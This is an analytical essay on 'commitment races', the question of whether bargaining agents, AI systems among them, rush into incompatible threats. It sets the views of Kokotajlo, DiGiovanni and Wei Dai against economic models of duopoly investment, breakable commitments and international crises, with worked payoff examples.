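The remaining possibility is that Alice and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as settling the other's. Bob would then make a fair demand because he expects Alice to reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni doubts that such similarity is guaranteed, since even agents with the same decision theory may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations.

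DiGiovanni claims only that agreement isn't guaranteed. He says it seems false that either failure or risking a costly conflict is inevitable. His argument also depends on what the agents believe. If Alice thought Bob was visiting the server to catch and refuse greedy demands, his visit would give her no reason to ask for more.

DiGiovanni concludes more broadly that an equilibrium is a lot to expect of agents who are unsure of each other's strategies. Here they also have a reason to remain unsure, because learning enough to reach an equilibrium may put them in one that is worse for them. He thinks that evidence from Bob's past behaviour leaves Alice with many reasonable views of what Bob will do, since Bob's earlier dealings may have been for lower stakes or under the protection of a government, and Bob may have changed his mind about other agents since then. In DiGiovanni's account, then,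 conflict becomes possible when we drop the assumption that perfect players reach an equilibrium.

DiGiovanni is wary of the term "commitment races", which he finds helpful in some contexts but thinks carries associations his argument doesn't need. He also avoids explaining Bob's behaviour by saying that Bob reasons as if he moved first in logical time, because that doesn't show why Bob expects to do better that way. In DiGiovanni's version, Alice and Bob don't need to hurry. They could lock in their programs years apart, each having refused to look at the other's. This still resembles Kokotajlo's race, which doesn't depend on clock time either.

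### Kokotajlo's later view and Wei Dai's doubt

Kokotajlo now thinks the agents in his original argument are unstable. An agent that understands commitment races can see that being a consequentialist, in his narrow sense, is dangerous, which gives it a reason to become something else. He also doubts that realistic agents will start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. Evolution, culture or training will probably have given them some defences against exploitation.

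Kokotajlo says that these defences reverse the incentive to commit if many people will resist threats, because a bully then wastes resources, gets into nasty fights and may find the others ganging up on him. This is a considerable concession to the sceptics, since the race now depends on how many agents yield to threats, or at least on how many the others think will yield.

He has suggested several defences that an AI might use. It could have a built-in detector for exploitation and refuse any action that sets the detector off. It could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. It could also learn from history how well different ideas of fairness have worked between people from different cultures.

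DiGiovanni objected that a rule against being exploited works only if would-be exploiters adapt to it. Those exploiters may have reasoned the same way, decided that compromise would cost them bargaining power, and adopted a rule against backing down. Kokotajlo replied that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. He accepted that others could still hurt such an agent badly. Both think that some asymmetries favour the fairer agents, but neither is confident that these are enough to eliminate the problem.

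Kokotajlo nevertheless expects AI systems to handle such conflicts much better than people do, and to form a society at least as cooperative as dath ilan, a fictional utopia invented by Yudkowsky. He still counts the problem among his top priorities. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several common arguments for that view unconvincing and overconfident.

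Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, thinks Kokotajlo is too optimistic. He argues that people are bad at resisting threats. Many give in to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better. Kokotajlo agreed about those that defer. He thinks a good part of the probability of really nasty conflict from AI, possibly most of it, comes from cases where AIs defer to people. Another large part comes from cases where people, knowingly or not, build naive consequentialists and release them.

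Dai also doubts that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He has worked on it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he thinks others have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described how he would respond to an unfair demand in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that reasoning into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

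Dai thinks there may be no cleaner answer than for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps while also trading and cooperating. Kokotajlo accepts that description. He suspects there may be no simple decision algorithm that does well among many different agents who can study each other and change themselves, and that a wise person with good tools might do better than any standard theory.

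## Whether uncertainty makes early commitment a bad bet

Committing early is risky for an agent that can't foresee the situations its commitment will have to cover. A reader raised this objection in the 2019 discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, adding that an agent that cares about long-term consequences can sensibly give up some power now to stay flexible. The reader also argued that since people are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can break them, an agent that really could enforce its own promises should be far more hesitant.

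Kokotajlo answered that agents will take this disadvantage into account and still commit earlier than would suit them all. That leaves open how large the disadvantage has to be before they stop racing.

### How much ignorance stops a race

Suppose, for illustration, that two agents have ten units to divide. If neither commits, they get 5 each. If one commits, it gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If both commit, there is no deal and both get 0. The first-mover advantage is therefore 8 − 5 = 3. An agent that commits also has an expected loss *c* from the chance that the commitment is a mistake. For example, if there is a one-in-four chance of a mistake that loses 4 units, *c* is 1.

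Suppose the other agent commits with probability *p*. Committing then yields 8(1 − *p*) − *c* on average, and holding back yields 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so committing is better when 3 − 5*p* exceeds *c*. In the symmetric equilibrium, both agents commit with probability *p* = (3 − *c*)/5, and neither could gain by changing it.

| Expected cost of a mistake (*c*) | Each agent commits | Both commit | Each agent expects |
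|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% of the time | 36% of the time | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 4.4 |
| 3 or more | never | never | 5 |

When the agents lose nothing from a mistake, they deadlock in more than a third of their meetings and get 3.2 each on average, compared with 5 each if neither committed. As the loss from a mistake, *c*, rises, they race less, and both do better because the risk deters the other agent too. But the race ends only when the expected loss from a mistake is as large as the first-mover advantage, for instance when an agent that commits has an even chance of losing 6 units in a dispute over 10.

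An agent that can truly bind itself loses more from a mistake because it can never correct it. If permanence raised *c* from 1 to 4, neither agent would commit. But if the agents were dividing a hundred units in the same proportions, the first-mover advantage would be 30, and a loss of 4 would hardly deter them. Permanence therefore discourages racing most when the possible losses from a mistake are large compared with the prize.

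So far the agents have had to decide now or never. If they can wait and learn, they have less reason to do so when they expect to race later. Suppose *c* is 4 today and will be 0 tomorrow, once the agents have learned what they need to know. Today's cost is greater than the first-mover advantage of 3. But if both agents wait, they will face the race in the first row of the table tomorrow, which is worth only 3.2 to each, while an agent that commits alone today gets 8 − 4 = 4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore commits today about 12% of the time, and only a cost of 4.8 or more would stop them from committing today entirely.

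### Commitment and flexibility in business

Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in markets with two firms (duopolies). The usual commitment is to build capacity early. A firm that has already paid for a big factory will produce a lot, so its rival does better to stay small. A firm that waits can choose the size of its factory when it knows more about demand and costs.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, compared committing early with staying flexible. In their set-up, as Ruble (2016) describes it in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, the leading firm can invest either before or after it learns how strong demand is, but not both. They assumed that the price falls by the same amount for each additional unit on the market. The firm then prefers to commit early unless demand is so volatile that flexibility is worth more than the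 first-mover advantage.

An example of Ruble's lets us calculate how much uncertainty makes waiting better than committing, although the uncertainty in it is about the price of capital rather than demand. The product sells for 1 minus the two firms' total output. A unit of capital costs 0.5 today and will later cost either 0.5 − *a* or 0.5 + *a*, with equal probability. If its rival waits, a firm that commits earns 1/32, or about 0.031, on average. A firm that also waits earns an average of (1 + 4*a*²)/36, which rises with *a* because the firm can buy more capital if the price falls and less if it rises. With no uncertainty, waiting earns about 0.028, so committing is better. When *a* is 0.2, waiting earns about 0.032 and is slightly better. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.18, a price change of roughly 35% in either direction.

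This result depends on the rule that the firm can't invest both early and late. The economist Maggi studied a version in which a firm can build some capacity early and add more later. The firm then always does better by committing to at least some capacity, provided that costs can't rise so far that nobody would produce anything. *Committing before uncertainty in a Dixitian theory of investment* (Ruble, 2015) likewise concludes that commitment is generally worth the lost flexibility if a firm can split its investment in two.

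But the advantage that remains can be tiny. In Ruble's example with *a* at 0.4, a firm that can split its investment commits to a capacity of only 0.05, and its expected profit is less than 0.2% higher than if it had waited. Great uncertainty can therefore make the incentive to go first too small to matter, even though it doesn't remove it. Partial commitments may do more harm in bargaining, where two of them can be enough to rule out any agreement, as the case of Alice and Bob showed.

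In these models, only one firm can lead. *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) instead models two identical firms that each decide whether to invest early or wait until they know the demand. Investment lowers a firm's production costs, so it produces more. In one version, a firm that invests early fixes the amount at once, as it would by buying a finished factory. In the other, the firms choose when to invest, see each other's choice, and then decide how much to invest, which is closer to what happens when construction takes years.

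The table shows what their formulas imply for one of the capital costs they consider. It measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of demand, given as a percentage of the gap between the highest price buyers are expected to pay and the basic cost of producing a unit.

| Uncertainty about demand | Amount fixed at once | Timing seen first |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 27% | Both commit | Both commit |
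| About 27% to 32% | One commits | Both commit |
| About 32% to 36% | Neither commits | Both or neither |
| Above about 36% | Neither commits | Neither commits |

When firms fix the amount at once, one firm drops out of the race as uncertainty rises, and then the other does too. At levels of uncertainty where only one firm commits, each would rather lead than follow, and the model doesn't determine which one leads. Dewit and Leahy note another equilibrium, in which both firms commit with the same probability. As in the worked example, this probability is lower when uncertainty is greater.

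When firms see each other's timing first, it takes more uncertainty to stop them from investing early. A firm that waits while its rival goes ahead gives the rival a reason to invest more, so a firm may invest early just to avoid falling behind. Dewit and Leahy call this defensive commitment, and they cite a case study of the chemical industry in which Kerr-McGee announced its investment plans before its rival Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its plans. When uncertainty is between about 32% and 36%, a firm wants to invest early only if the other does. Both would earn more if both waited, but they may still race.

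When uncertainty is low and both of these firms invest early, each earns less than if both had waited, but more than if it had waited while its rival invested. In Chicken, by contrast, going straight against a committed driver is worse than swerving. A bargainer who learns of a rival's commitment therefore has less reason to match it than a firm does, and less uncertainty may be enough to stop bargainers from racing.

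Agents who know little about the future aren't always better off keeping their options open. *Inflexible Repositioning* (Cong and Zhou, 2019) models two firms that choose positions in a market and can change them later. If uncertainty about demand is large enough, one firm commits never to move and the other stays flexible. The commitment can benefit both firms, and rigidity becomes more valuable relative to flexibility as uncertainty grows. This isn't an example of a harmful race, though, because the firms settle into different roles.

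### Pre-emption and the value of waiting

In finance, an opportunity to make an irreversible investment is called a real option. Like an option to buy shares, it is valuable partly because its holder can wait to see how things turn out and then decline. An investor without rivals should wait longer when the future is more uncertain. A rival gives the investor a reason to pre-empt, which means investing early so that the rival can't invest first.

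In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) combined the two motives. Two investors can each pay a fixed cost, once, for a project whose income varies randomly. Whoever invests first earns the income alone for a while. Neither can wait for the ideal moment, because the other would invest just before it, so the first investment happens as soon as leading is as good as following.

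In the model, an investor without rivals waits until income reaches *β*/(*β* − 1) times the break-even level, where *β* depends on the interest rate, expected growth and volatility. With an interest rate of 5%, no expected growth and a volatility of 20% a year, *β* is about 2.16, and the investor waits until income is 86% above break-even. If there is a rival, and each would get half of what a sole investor would once both have invested, the first investment comes when income is only about 26% above break-even. With a volatility of 10%, the two figures are 37% and 5%.

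Greater uncertainty still delays the first investment in this example, but competition removes most of the delay. If the investors maximized their joint gains, the first investment would come at the same point as for an investor without rivals. The difference between 26% and 86% therefore measures how much too early they move, and it indicates a strong pull towards early commitment in this one imaginary market.

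Mason and Weeds also found that greater uncertainty can make the first investor move sooner when the second investor's arrival raises the first one's income, as when a new shop brings more customers to a street. More uncertainty may then increase the value of leading by more than it increases the value of following. A sufficient condition is that *β* times the proportional increase in the leader's income exceeds the follower's income as a share of what a sole investor would earn. When volatility is only 2%, *β* is about 16, so an increase of about 6% is enough. This result is less relevant to bargaining over a fixed prize, where a second commitment usually hurts the agent that made the first.

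Two firms that could both gain from going first can sometimes avoid pre-empting each other. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2015) analyzed the general case of two firms that can make an irreversible investment. He found some conditions under which they can avoid pre-emption, and times when no equilibrium allows them to delay any longer.

In the model with two investors, both receive news about the project without having to look for it. If agents have to gather information themselves, the fear of pre-emption can keep them from learning anything. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes two players who can act immediately or first learn more about which action is better, at the risk that the other will act in the meantime. Learning is most attractive when a player is quite unsure which action is right. Yet for some players this unsure, there is an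 equilibrium in which both immediately choose an action at random, because each one's random choice reduces what the other could gain by learning. In another kind of equilibrium, the players randomize between acting now and acting later, which makes pre-emption harder. Very uncertain agents may therefore either delay or act immediately without learning more.

Uncertainty can also make it attractive to go second. *A Competitive Duopoly where Information Spillovers can be Mutually Advantageous* starts with two firms that race to commit, then makes demand uncertain. If the follower can learn about demand from the leader, one firm may enter after the other without any race, and both may be better off than in a race. This can happen only if the follower learns enough to make up for its worse position. The same could be true of bargainers if a rival's commitment revealed something useful about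 the resource they were dividing.

### When the unknown is the other side

The uncertainty so far has mostly been about the world, such as future demand or the value of a project, and this kind usually favors waiting. The reader who objected to Kokotajlo described the race as one of knowledge rather than time, since an agent that predicts better loses less by committing. In the worked example, suppose *c* is 1 for one agent and 4 for the other. The second never gains by committing, so the first can safely commit and gets 7, while the second gets 2.

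Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that more knowledge always gives an agent more power. Knowledge about the world helps an agent choose a good commitment, but knowledge about a rival's commitments may lead the agent to give in to them.

Yao (2024), in *Brook no compromise*, modeled bargainers who don't know how tough their opponents are. Two groups, such as the wings of a political party, dislike the status quo but want different reforms. At random moments, a group gets a chance to permanently rule out the other's preferred reform. The other group must then accept the remaining reform or keep the status quo. A "hard" group would rather keep the status quo than accept its rival's reform, while a "soft" group would accept it. Each group knows only its own type.

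If the types were public, two soft groups would each try to commit at the first opportunity, and the slower one would accept the result. Uncertainty makes soft groups hold back. Since a hard group commits as soon as it can, the longer a rival goes without committing, the more likely it is to be soft. A soft group waits until it is confident enough that its rival will accept, but it can't wait forever, because a soft rival is making the same calculation about it.

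Yao derives the odds at which a soft group stops waiting. The group commits once the odds that its rival is hard have fallen to

½ × (*h* + *s*)/*h* × *D*.

Here *h* is the rate at which hard groups either commit or have their type exposed by a leak, and *s* is the rate at which soft groups get opportunities to commit. *D* measures how much a soft group cares about getting its own way. It is the group's gain from its own reform rather than its rival's, divided by its gain from its rival's reform rather than the status quo.

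In one of Yao's examples, *h* is 1, *s* is one-third and *D* is one-half, so a soft group commits once the odds that its rival is hard fall to one to three, a 25% chance. Leaks expose soft groups at a rate of one-third. A group that is initially 80% sure its rival is hard then waits about 3.7 periods, whereas a hard rival takes only one period on average to commit or be exposed. Waiting is worthwhile because a soft group facing a hard rival would cause an avoidable stalemate 25% of the time if it didn't wait, but less than 1% of the time after waiting 3.7 periods.

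The result reverses when a soft group is confident from the start that its rival will give way. In the example, a soft group commits at the first opportunity if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that its rival is hard. A group that cares a lot about getting its own reform also commits sooner. Yao illustrates the danger with the 2017 attempt to repeal part of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives brought their bill to the floor expecting the party's conservative Freedom Caucus to support it. The caucus wanted a more radical repeal and withheld its votes, so the law that both sides disliked stayed in place.

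Yao finds that when leaks about soft groups are more frequent, these groups wait longer and are better off on average, even though a leak hurts the group it exposes. Once a group is exposed as soft, any rival, hard or soft, will try to commit against it, so the rival's behavior no longer reveals its type. The exposed group therefore learns about its rival more slowly and waits longer. This makes it less likely to get its preferred reform, but also makes the negotiation less likely to fail.

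Yao contrasts her model with one by Weeds from 2002, in which firms delay investing in research because they are unsure how profitable it will be. The groups in Yao's model delay because they are unsure how cooperative the other side is. The effect of this doubt also depends on where the bargaining starts. In standard models of reputation in bargaining, both sides begin with high demands, and some bargainers never back down. The longer nobody concedes, the more stubborn each side looks to the other. In Yao's model, both sides begin without commitments, so a rival that still hasn't committed looks more willing to compromise as time passes.

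Her results don't fully settle the dispute about commitment races, because her groups can't commit without knowing what the other has done. As soon as one group commits, the other sees it and responds, so two soft groups never deadlock. Kokotajlo is most worried about agents that bind themselves before they learn of each other's commitments. In the worked example, such an agent's best choice depends on its estimate of *p*, the probability that the other commits. If it puts *p* at 70%, it shouldn't commit even when mistakes do no harm, but at 10% it should commit unless *c* is at least 2.5. Below that threshold, two agents that both put *p* at 10% would always commit and therefore deadlock, even if each took full account of how little it knew about the world.

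Rivals who don't know which of them will end up stronger can have a reason to commit early to a joint agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would dominate without an agreement. The deal is easier to reach before they find out, because a country that knew it would dominate would have less reason to share. Since both sides accept the same terms, committing early doesn't leave them with incompatible demands.

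## Whether commitments that form slowly and can be broken still produce a race

A driver who throws away the steering wheel commits in a second and can never undo it. Most people commit more slowly and less completely. A union official stirs up the members over several weeks, a firm builds a factory in stages, and both can still retreat at a loss. Sceptics argue that this gives bargainers time to see that their commitments will clash and a way to back out. Economists have studied breakable commitments since the early 1980s, and their models differ on whether the danger disappears, depending largely on what makes a commitment hold or fail.

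### Attempts that may fail

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's tactic in 1982. As *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) describes it, two players simultaneously announce what share of a prize they demand. If the demands are compatible, they divide the prize accordingly. If not, each player privately learns what it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. In the simplest version, a player who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize is worth, so it is either free to retreat or unable to. A player who demands a lot is betting that it will be unable to retreat and that its opponent will be free to. If neither can retreat, both get nothing.

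Crawford showed that rational players may take this bet, and that when high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Dutta gets a similar result from a slightly simpler version. If each player's cost is high with probability *q*, there is always an equilibrium in which they fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one-half, deadlock is possible in every equilibrium.

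Weak commitments make deadlock harder to rule out, as the earlier example of two agents dividing ten units helps show. The agents get 5 each if neither commits and nothing if both do. If only one commits, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Suppose now that each attempt to commit holds only with probability *q*, and that an agent whose attempt fails loses nothing and can still give way. This version ignores the loss from committing in ignorance.

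If both agents attempt, each gets 5(1 − *q*²) on average. An agent that holds back while the other attempts gets 5 − 3*q*, so attempting is better whenever *q* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, always attempting would lead to too many deadlocks, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent attempts with probability 0.6/*q*.

| Chance that an attempt holds (*q*) | Each agent attempts | Both end up committed | Each agent expects |
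|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | always | 1% of the time | 4.95 |
| 30% | always | 9% | 4.55 |
| 50% | always | 25% | 3.75 |
| 60% | always | 36% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 75% of the time | 36% | 3.2 |
| 99% | about 61% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |

The race in this example does not depend on commitments being perfectly reliable. If they are 99% reliable, the agents try to commit slightly more often and deadlock just as much. Until reliability falls to 60%, the agents make up for each drop in reliability with more attempts, so the deadlock rate stays the same. Below 60% they are already trying every time, so deadlocks become rarer, but the agents are fairly safe only when commitments are very unreliable.

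The example assumes that a failed attempt carries no penalty, which matters most for the commitments least likely to hold. An attempt adds at most 3*q* to an agent's expected payoff, so nobody tries to commit if the penalty for trying is larger than that. When *q* is 10%, any penalty above 0.3 units stops every attempt, but when *q* is 60%, the penalty has to be above 1.8 units.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a related model in 2008. It also fixes the chance *q* that an attempt succeeds, but lets the players choose how much to demand. If an attempt reduces a player's payoff only slightly and may fail, both players demand the entire prize and end up in conflict with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, two other outcomes are possible, in each of which one player takes everything and the other doesn't try to commit. Commitments that never fail can deter a rival because a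 player who is sure that its opponent is committed gains nothing by making an attempt, whereas a player whose opponent may fail has a reason to try.

These results depend on when the players can act. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that aggressive, incompatible attempts to commit may be unavoidable in the 2008 model if bargainers can make them only before negotiations begin.

### When backing down has a price

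In these models, a commitment either holds or fails. Many real commitments can be broken at a penalty, which a bargainer can weigh against the benefits of retreating. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied two bargainers who each commit to a share of a cake but can accept less if they take a penalty. The final division follows the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted for these penalties. Under certain assumptions about the penalties, the model has a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer gets more if each further concession would add more to its penalty.

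For example, suppose A incurs a penalty of one unit for every unit it concedes, while B can concede without penalty. A then gets two-thirds of the cake. If A demands 80% instead, the compromise gives it 70%, but the penalty for conceding 10% leaves it with only 60%. B can't gain by demanding more either. The demands therefore add up to exactly one cake, and there is no deadlock.

More generally, when bargainers know each other's revocation costs and choose for themselves whether to back down, commitment typically affects only who gets what, according to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). That supports the sceptics, but bargainers still have an incentive to raise their own revocation costs. In the cake example, if B also arranged to lose one unit for every unit it conceded, the two would return to equal shares. They could compete to acquire such penalties, and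 anything they spent doing so would be wasted.

Bargainers often don't know how much they would lose by backing down until after they have made their demands. Dutta gives the example of the activist Anna Hazare, who clashed with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could tell in advance which way public opinion would go. Hazare won unprecedented support, so giving in would have lost him credibility with many people. Rallies and opinion polls made this obvious to everyone, and the government eventually backed down.

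Dutta's main model describes this kind of situation. The players don't know the revocation costs when they make their demands, but learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. The costs can range from zero to more than the whole prize is worth. If both players face the same cost, the danger of deadlock disappears.

To see why, suppose that A demands 80% of the prize and B demands 60%, and that the penalty for backing down turns out to be 30% of the prize. A's higher demand leaves B only 20% if it concedes, which is less than the penalty, so B prefers no deal. B's demand leaves A 40%, which is more than the penalty, so A prefers to concede. If the penalty is only 10%, each would rather concede than deadlock, but Dutta shows that slight uncertainty about its exact size still leads the player with the higher demand to back down. Whenever the demands are incompatible, at least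 one player would therefore do better to ask for less.

If the players face separate costs of backing down, Dutta's result rules out deadlock only if those costs tend to be high enough. For any given fraction of the prize, the chance that a player's cost exceeds it must be at least as high as if every cost from zero to the whole prize were equally likely. So, as in the worked example, making commitments easier to break isn't always a remedy.

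Crawford's model with two possible costs has equilibria in which the chance that a commitment holds doesn't depend on how much the player demanded. The 2008 model assumes this. In Dutta's main model, a larger demand makes the opponent more likely to stand firm. His model fits politicians who weigh an embarrassing retreat against a bad deal, while the older models fit a device that works or fails regardless of what its owner demanded.

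Experiments suggest that people use both firm and breakable commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a study in which Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders, the people receiving offers, choose the least they would accept and the penalty for accepting less. Many chose penalties too small to bind them fully. The people making offers conceded more to fully binding commitments. In some sessions, responders could see whether the other side had committed, but this didn't affect their own commitments, so the risk of deadlock doesn't seem to have restrained them.

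Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment made commitments impossible to revoke. Pairs divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In theory, a responder who could commit should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half. When both sides could commit, both again demanded about half. After some practice, nearly every pair reached agreement, a higher share than in a version without commitment. Unbreakable commitments caused few deadlocks because people used them to insist on an equal split. Agents without a shared idea of a fair division might deadlock more often.

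### Commitments that harden over time

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, gives the strongest support to the objection that commitment is gradual. In its model, two players announce what they will do on a fixed future date, and each sees all of the other's announcements. They can change their minds as often as they like, but each change incurs a penalty that starts at zero and rises until, near the deadline, no change is worth making.

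In one of Caruana and Einav's examples, an established firm has to decide whether to fight a new rival, for instance by investing in extra capacity. The established firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Firm doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

In a model where the firm and its rival each make one decision, whichever binds itself first wins. The rival would enter if it could bind itself first, because the firm would then do best not to fight. But if the firm could commit to fighting before the rival moved, the rival would stay out.

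If commitment forms gradually, the order of moves doesn't matter. Once the rival has entered and the firm has started to fight, the firm would gain 3 by stopping, while the rival would gain 10 by leaving. When the cost of changing course is between 3 and 10, the firm will keep fighting, but the rival will still leave. The rival foresees this and never enters. The firm doesn't have to fight in advance, because starting would still be worth the cost if the rival entered. It gets 12, more than it would get by committing first in the simpler model.

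If changing course costs both sides the same, the side that gains less by giving way wins such a standoff, because the cost of retreating exceeds the benefit sooner for that side. Caruana and Einav's real example is the competition between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large aircraft. Both firms had started spending on development, but Boeing eventually backed off. The new aircraft would have competed most closely with Boeing's own 747, so Boeing had more to gain than Airbus did by backing off.

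Caruana and Einav prove that in almost all two-player games with a finite number of actions, the order and timing of moves make no difference as long as both players can revise their plans often enough. Committing before the other player then gives no advantage, so neither has a reason to race.

But their theorem requires switching costs to start at zero and rise continuously. An agent that can go from uncommitted to fully committed in one step skips the gradual stages that make timing irrelevant. The theorem also requires players to see each other's moves, so it doesn't cover the blind commitments that worry Kokotajlo most.

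The theorem also has exceptions that matter for races. When two players are exactly alike and want different outcomes, the order of moves can still determine who wins. In principle, any small difference between them removes this effect, but the more alike they are, the more chances to revise their plans this requires. So two almost identical AI systems with few chances to revise might still benefit from going first. With three or more players, the order can matter however often they move.

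Gradual commitment can be wasteful even when it doesn't lead to deadlock. A player may hold a position it doesn't want until changing course is no longer worthwhile for the other player. In one of Caruana and Einav's games, a player does this and then gives up 7 units of payoff to switch to the action it wanted all along. It ends up with 6, compared with 1 if it had played that action from the start.

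Commitments may also wear off. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), two negotiators commit to incompatible demands, and each commitment lapses at a random time. They agree when the first one lapses. If each commitment lasts a year on average, the first lapses after about six months, so the negotiators lose time rather than the whole prize. Their terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. But the negotiators still begin with incompatible demands, which suggests that temporary commitments limit the damage of a race without preventing it.

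Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models bargainers who are penalized for making concessions. They agree immediately if they know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. Otherwise, they may delay agreement and change their demands gradually.

### Punishment in proportion to the overlap

Agents could also limit the damage by making graded commitments, which punish overlapping demands in proportion to their overlap. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives a rule under which two agents who each claim 51% get 47% each.

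More generally, if both agents claim *z*% and *z* is at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*z*%, so each loses three percentage points for every point that both add to their claims. If both claim two-thirds or more, each gets nothing.

Under the rule, each agent destroys the other's excess, then destroys a little more if it still has less than it claimed. Without this second punishment, an agent would risk nothing by claiming too much. If it claimed 70% against a rival's 51%, it would end up with 49%, the same as if it had claimed 49%. With the second punishment, it gets only 28%.

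But the rival then gets 9%, although it could have had 30% by giving way. An agent that announces a claim of 70% first can therefore still expect a consequentialist to accept 30%. Graded commitments reduce the harm from small misjudgements but don't remove the first-mover advantage.

Making clashes less damaging can also make them more frequent. In the ten-unit example with perfectly reliable commitments, suppose a clash leaves each agent with 1 unit instead of nothing. Each agent then commits 75% of the time instead of 60%, and the share of meetings that end in a clash rises from 36% to about 56%. Each agent's average payoff falls from 3.2 units to 2.75, so both are worse off even though clashes are milder. If a clash leaves each with 2 units, the same as giving way, neither has a reason to hold back, so both commit and get 2 units.

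The post's author soon gave up the broader argument that agents could avoid racing by not simulating each other until they had committed. On 13 April 2025, the author still gave this a 75% chance of working, but worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it.

The flaw that the post's author found three days later is that making exceptions to a policy of refusing all ultimatums may bring the race back. An agent with this policy could make an exception for rivals that committed before they could have known about it, because those rivals can't have committed in order to exploit it. But a rival that commits blindly then gets what it demands. In a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining, the post's author proposed graded commitments again but no longer believed the post's other claims.

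### Contracts with a paid exit

Computer scientists have found a stronger case for breakable commitments in ordinary contracts. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied contracts in which either of two automated agents can leave without the other's consent by paying it a penalty agreed in advance. The agents don't have to list every event that might justify leaving.

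Suppose a contractor agrees to pay a supplier 100 for a task, with a penalty of 10 for leaving. If another supplier then offers to do the task for 80, the contractor can switch and pay 90 in total. The first supplier gets the penalty and is free to take other work. Sandholm and Lesser show that such contracts can raise both parties' expected payoffs and make deals possible that neither would risk if the contract were permanent.

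The parties may still keep a contract too long. Suppose the contractor has to decide first and thinks the supplier is equally likely to leave or stay. If the supplier leaves, the contractor can take the offer of 80 and collect a penalty of 10, for a net cost of 70. If the supplier stays, the contractor pays 100. Waiting costs 85 on average, less than the 90 it costs to leave, so the contractor waits. The supplier may wait for the same reason, and they can end up keeping a contract that both would be better off leaving, even after paying the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser find that breakable contracts are better overall despite this problem.

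Their result doesn't automatically apply to threats, because the target of a threat hasn't agreed to anything, whereas two parties sign a contract only if both expect to gain, and they can adjust the price and penalties until they do. An easy exit makes a contract more attractive to someone who is unsure about the future, but it makes a threat less effective because the target can wait for the threatener to back down. In the ten-unit example, an agent that has claimed 8 and meets another committed agent gains 2 by giving way. If it loses less than 2 by breaking its commitment, it will prefer giving way to deadlock, and a rival that knows this has a reason to hold out.

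Who receives the penalty also matters. In Sandholm and Lesser's contracts, it compensates the other party. If a threatener had to pay its target for backing down, the target would have even more reason to refuse. This arrangement could discourage threats, but someone who wants to make an effective threat probably wouldn't choose it. Schelling's house buyer made his bet with a third party, so the seller couldn't profit by making him lose it. The reluctance to leave first is the part of the contract result that applies most easily to threats, and it also makes a standoff between two threateners dangerous.

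### How leaders commit in international crises

International crises are probably the best human test of these ideas, since the stakes are high and no court can force governments to settle. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. Dutta treats it as a typical revocation cost, because its size is unknown when the leader makes the threat.

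*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a 1997 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, compares two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can tie their hands with a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops. Tying hands is a commitment because it makes backing down worse for them. Sinking costs doesn't have this effect, since the money is gone whether or not they back down.

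In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. The result supports one part of the argument for commitment races, that leaders may choose to bind themselves despite the danger. It doesn't show that everyone would be better off if leaders couldn't bind themselves.

Later research cast doubt on how often leaders tie their hands. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that audience costs worked as the theory predicted. Leaders generally thought it unwise to make threats that left them no way out, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether leaders kept their word. A year later, *Audience Costs*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that the mechanism was crucial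 in any of them.

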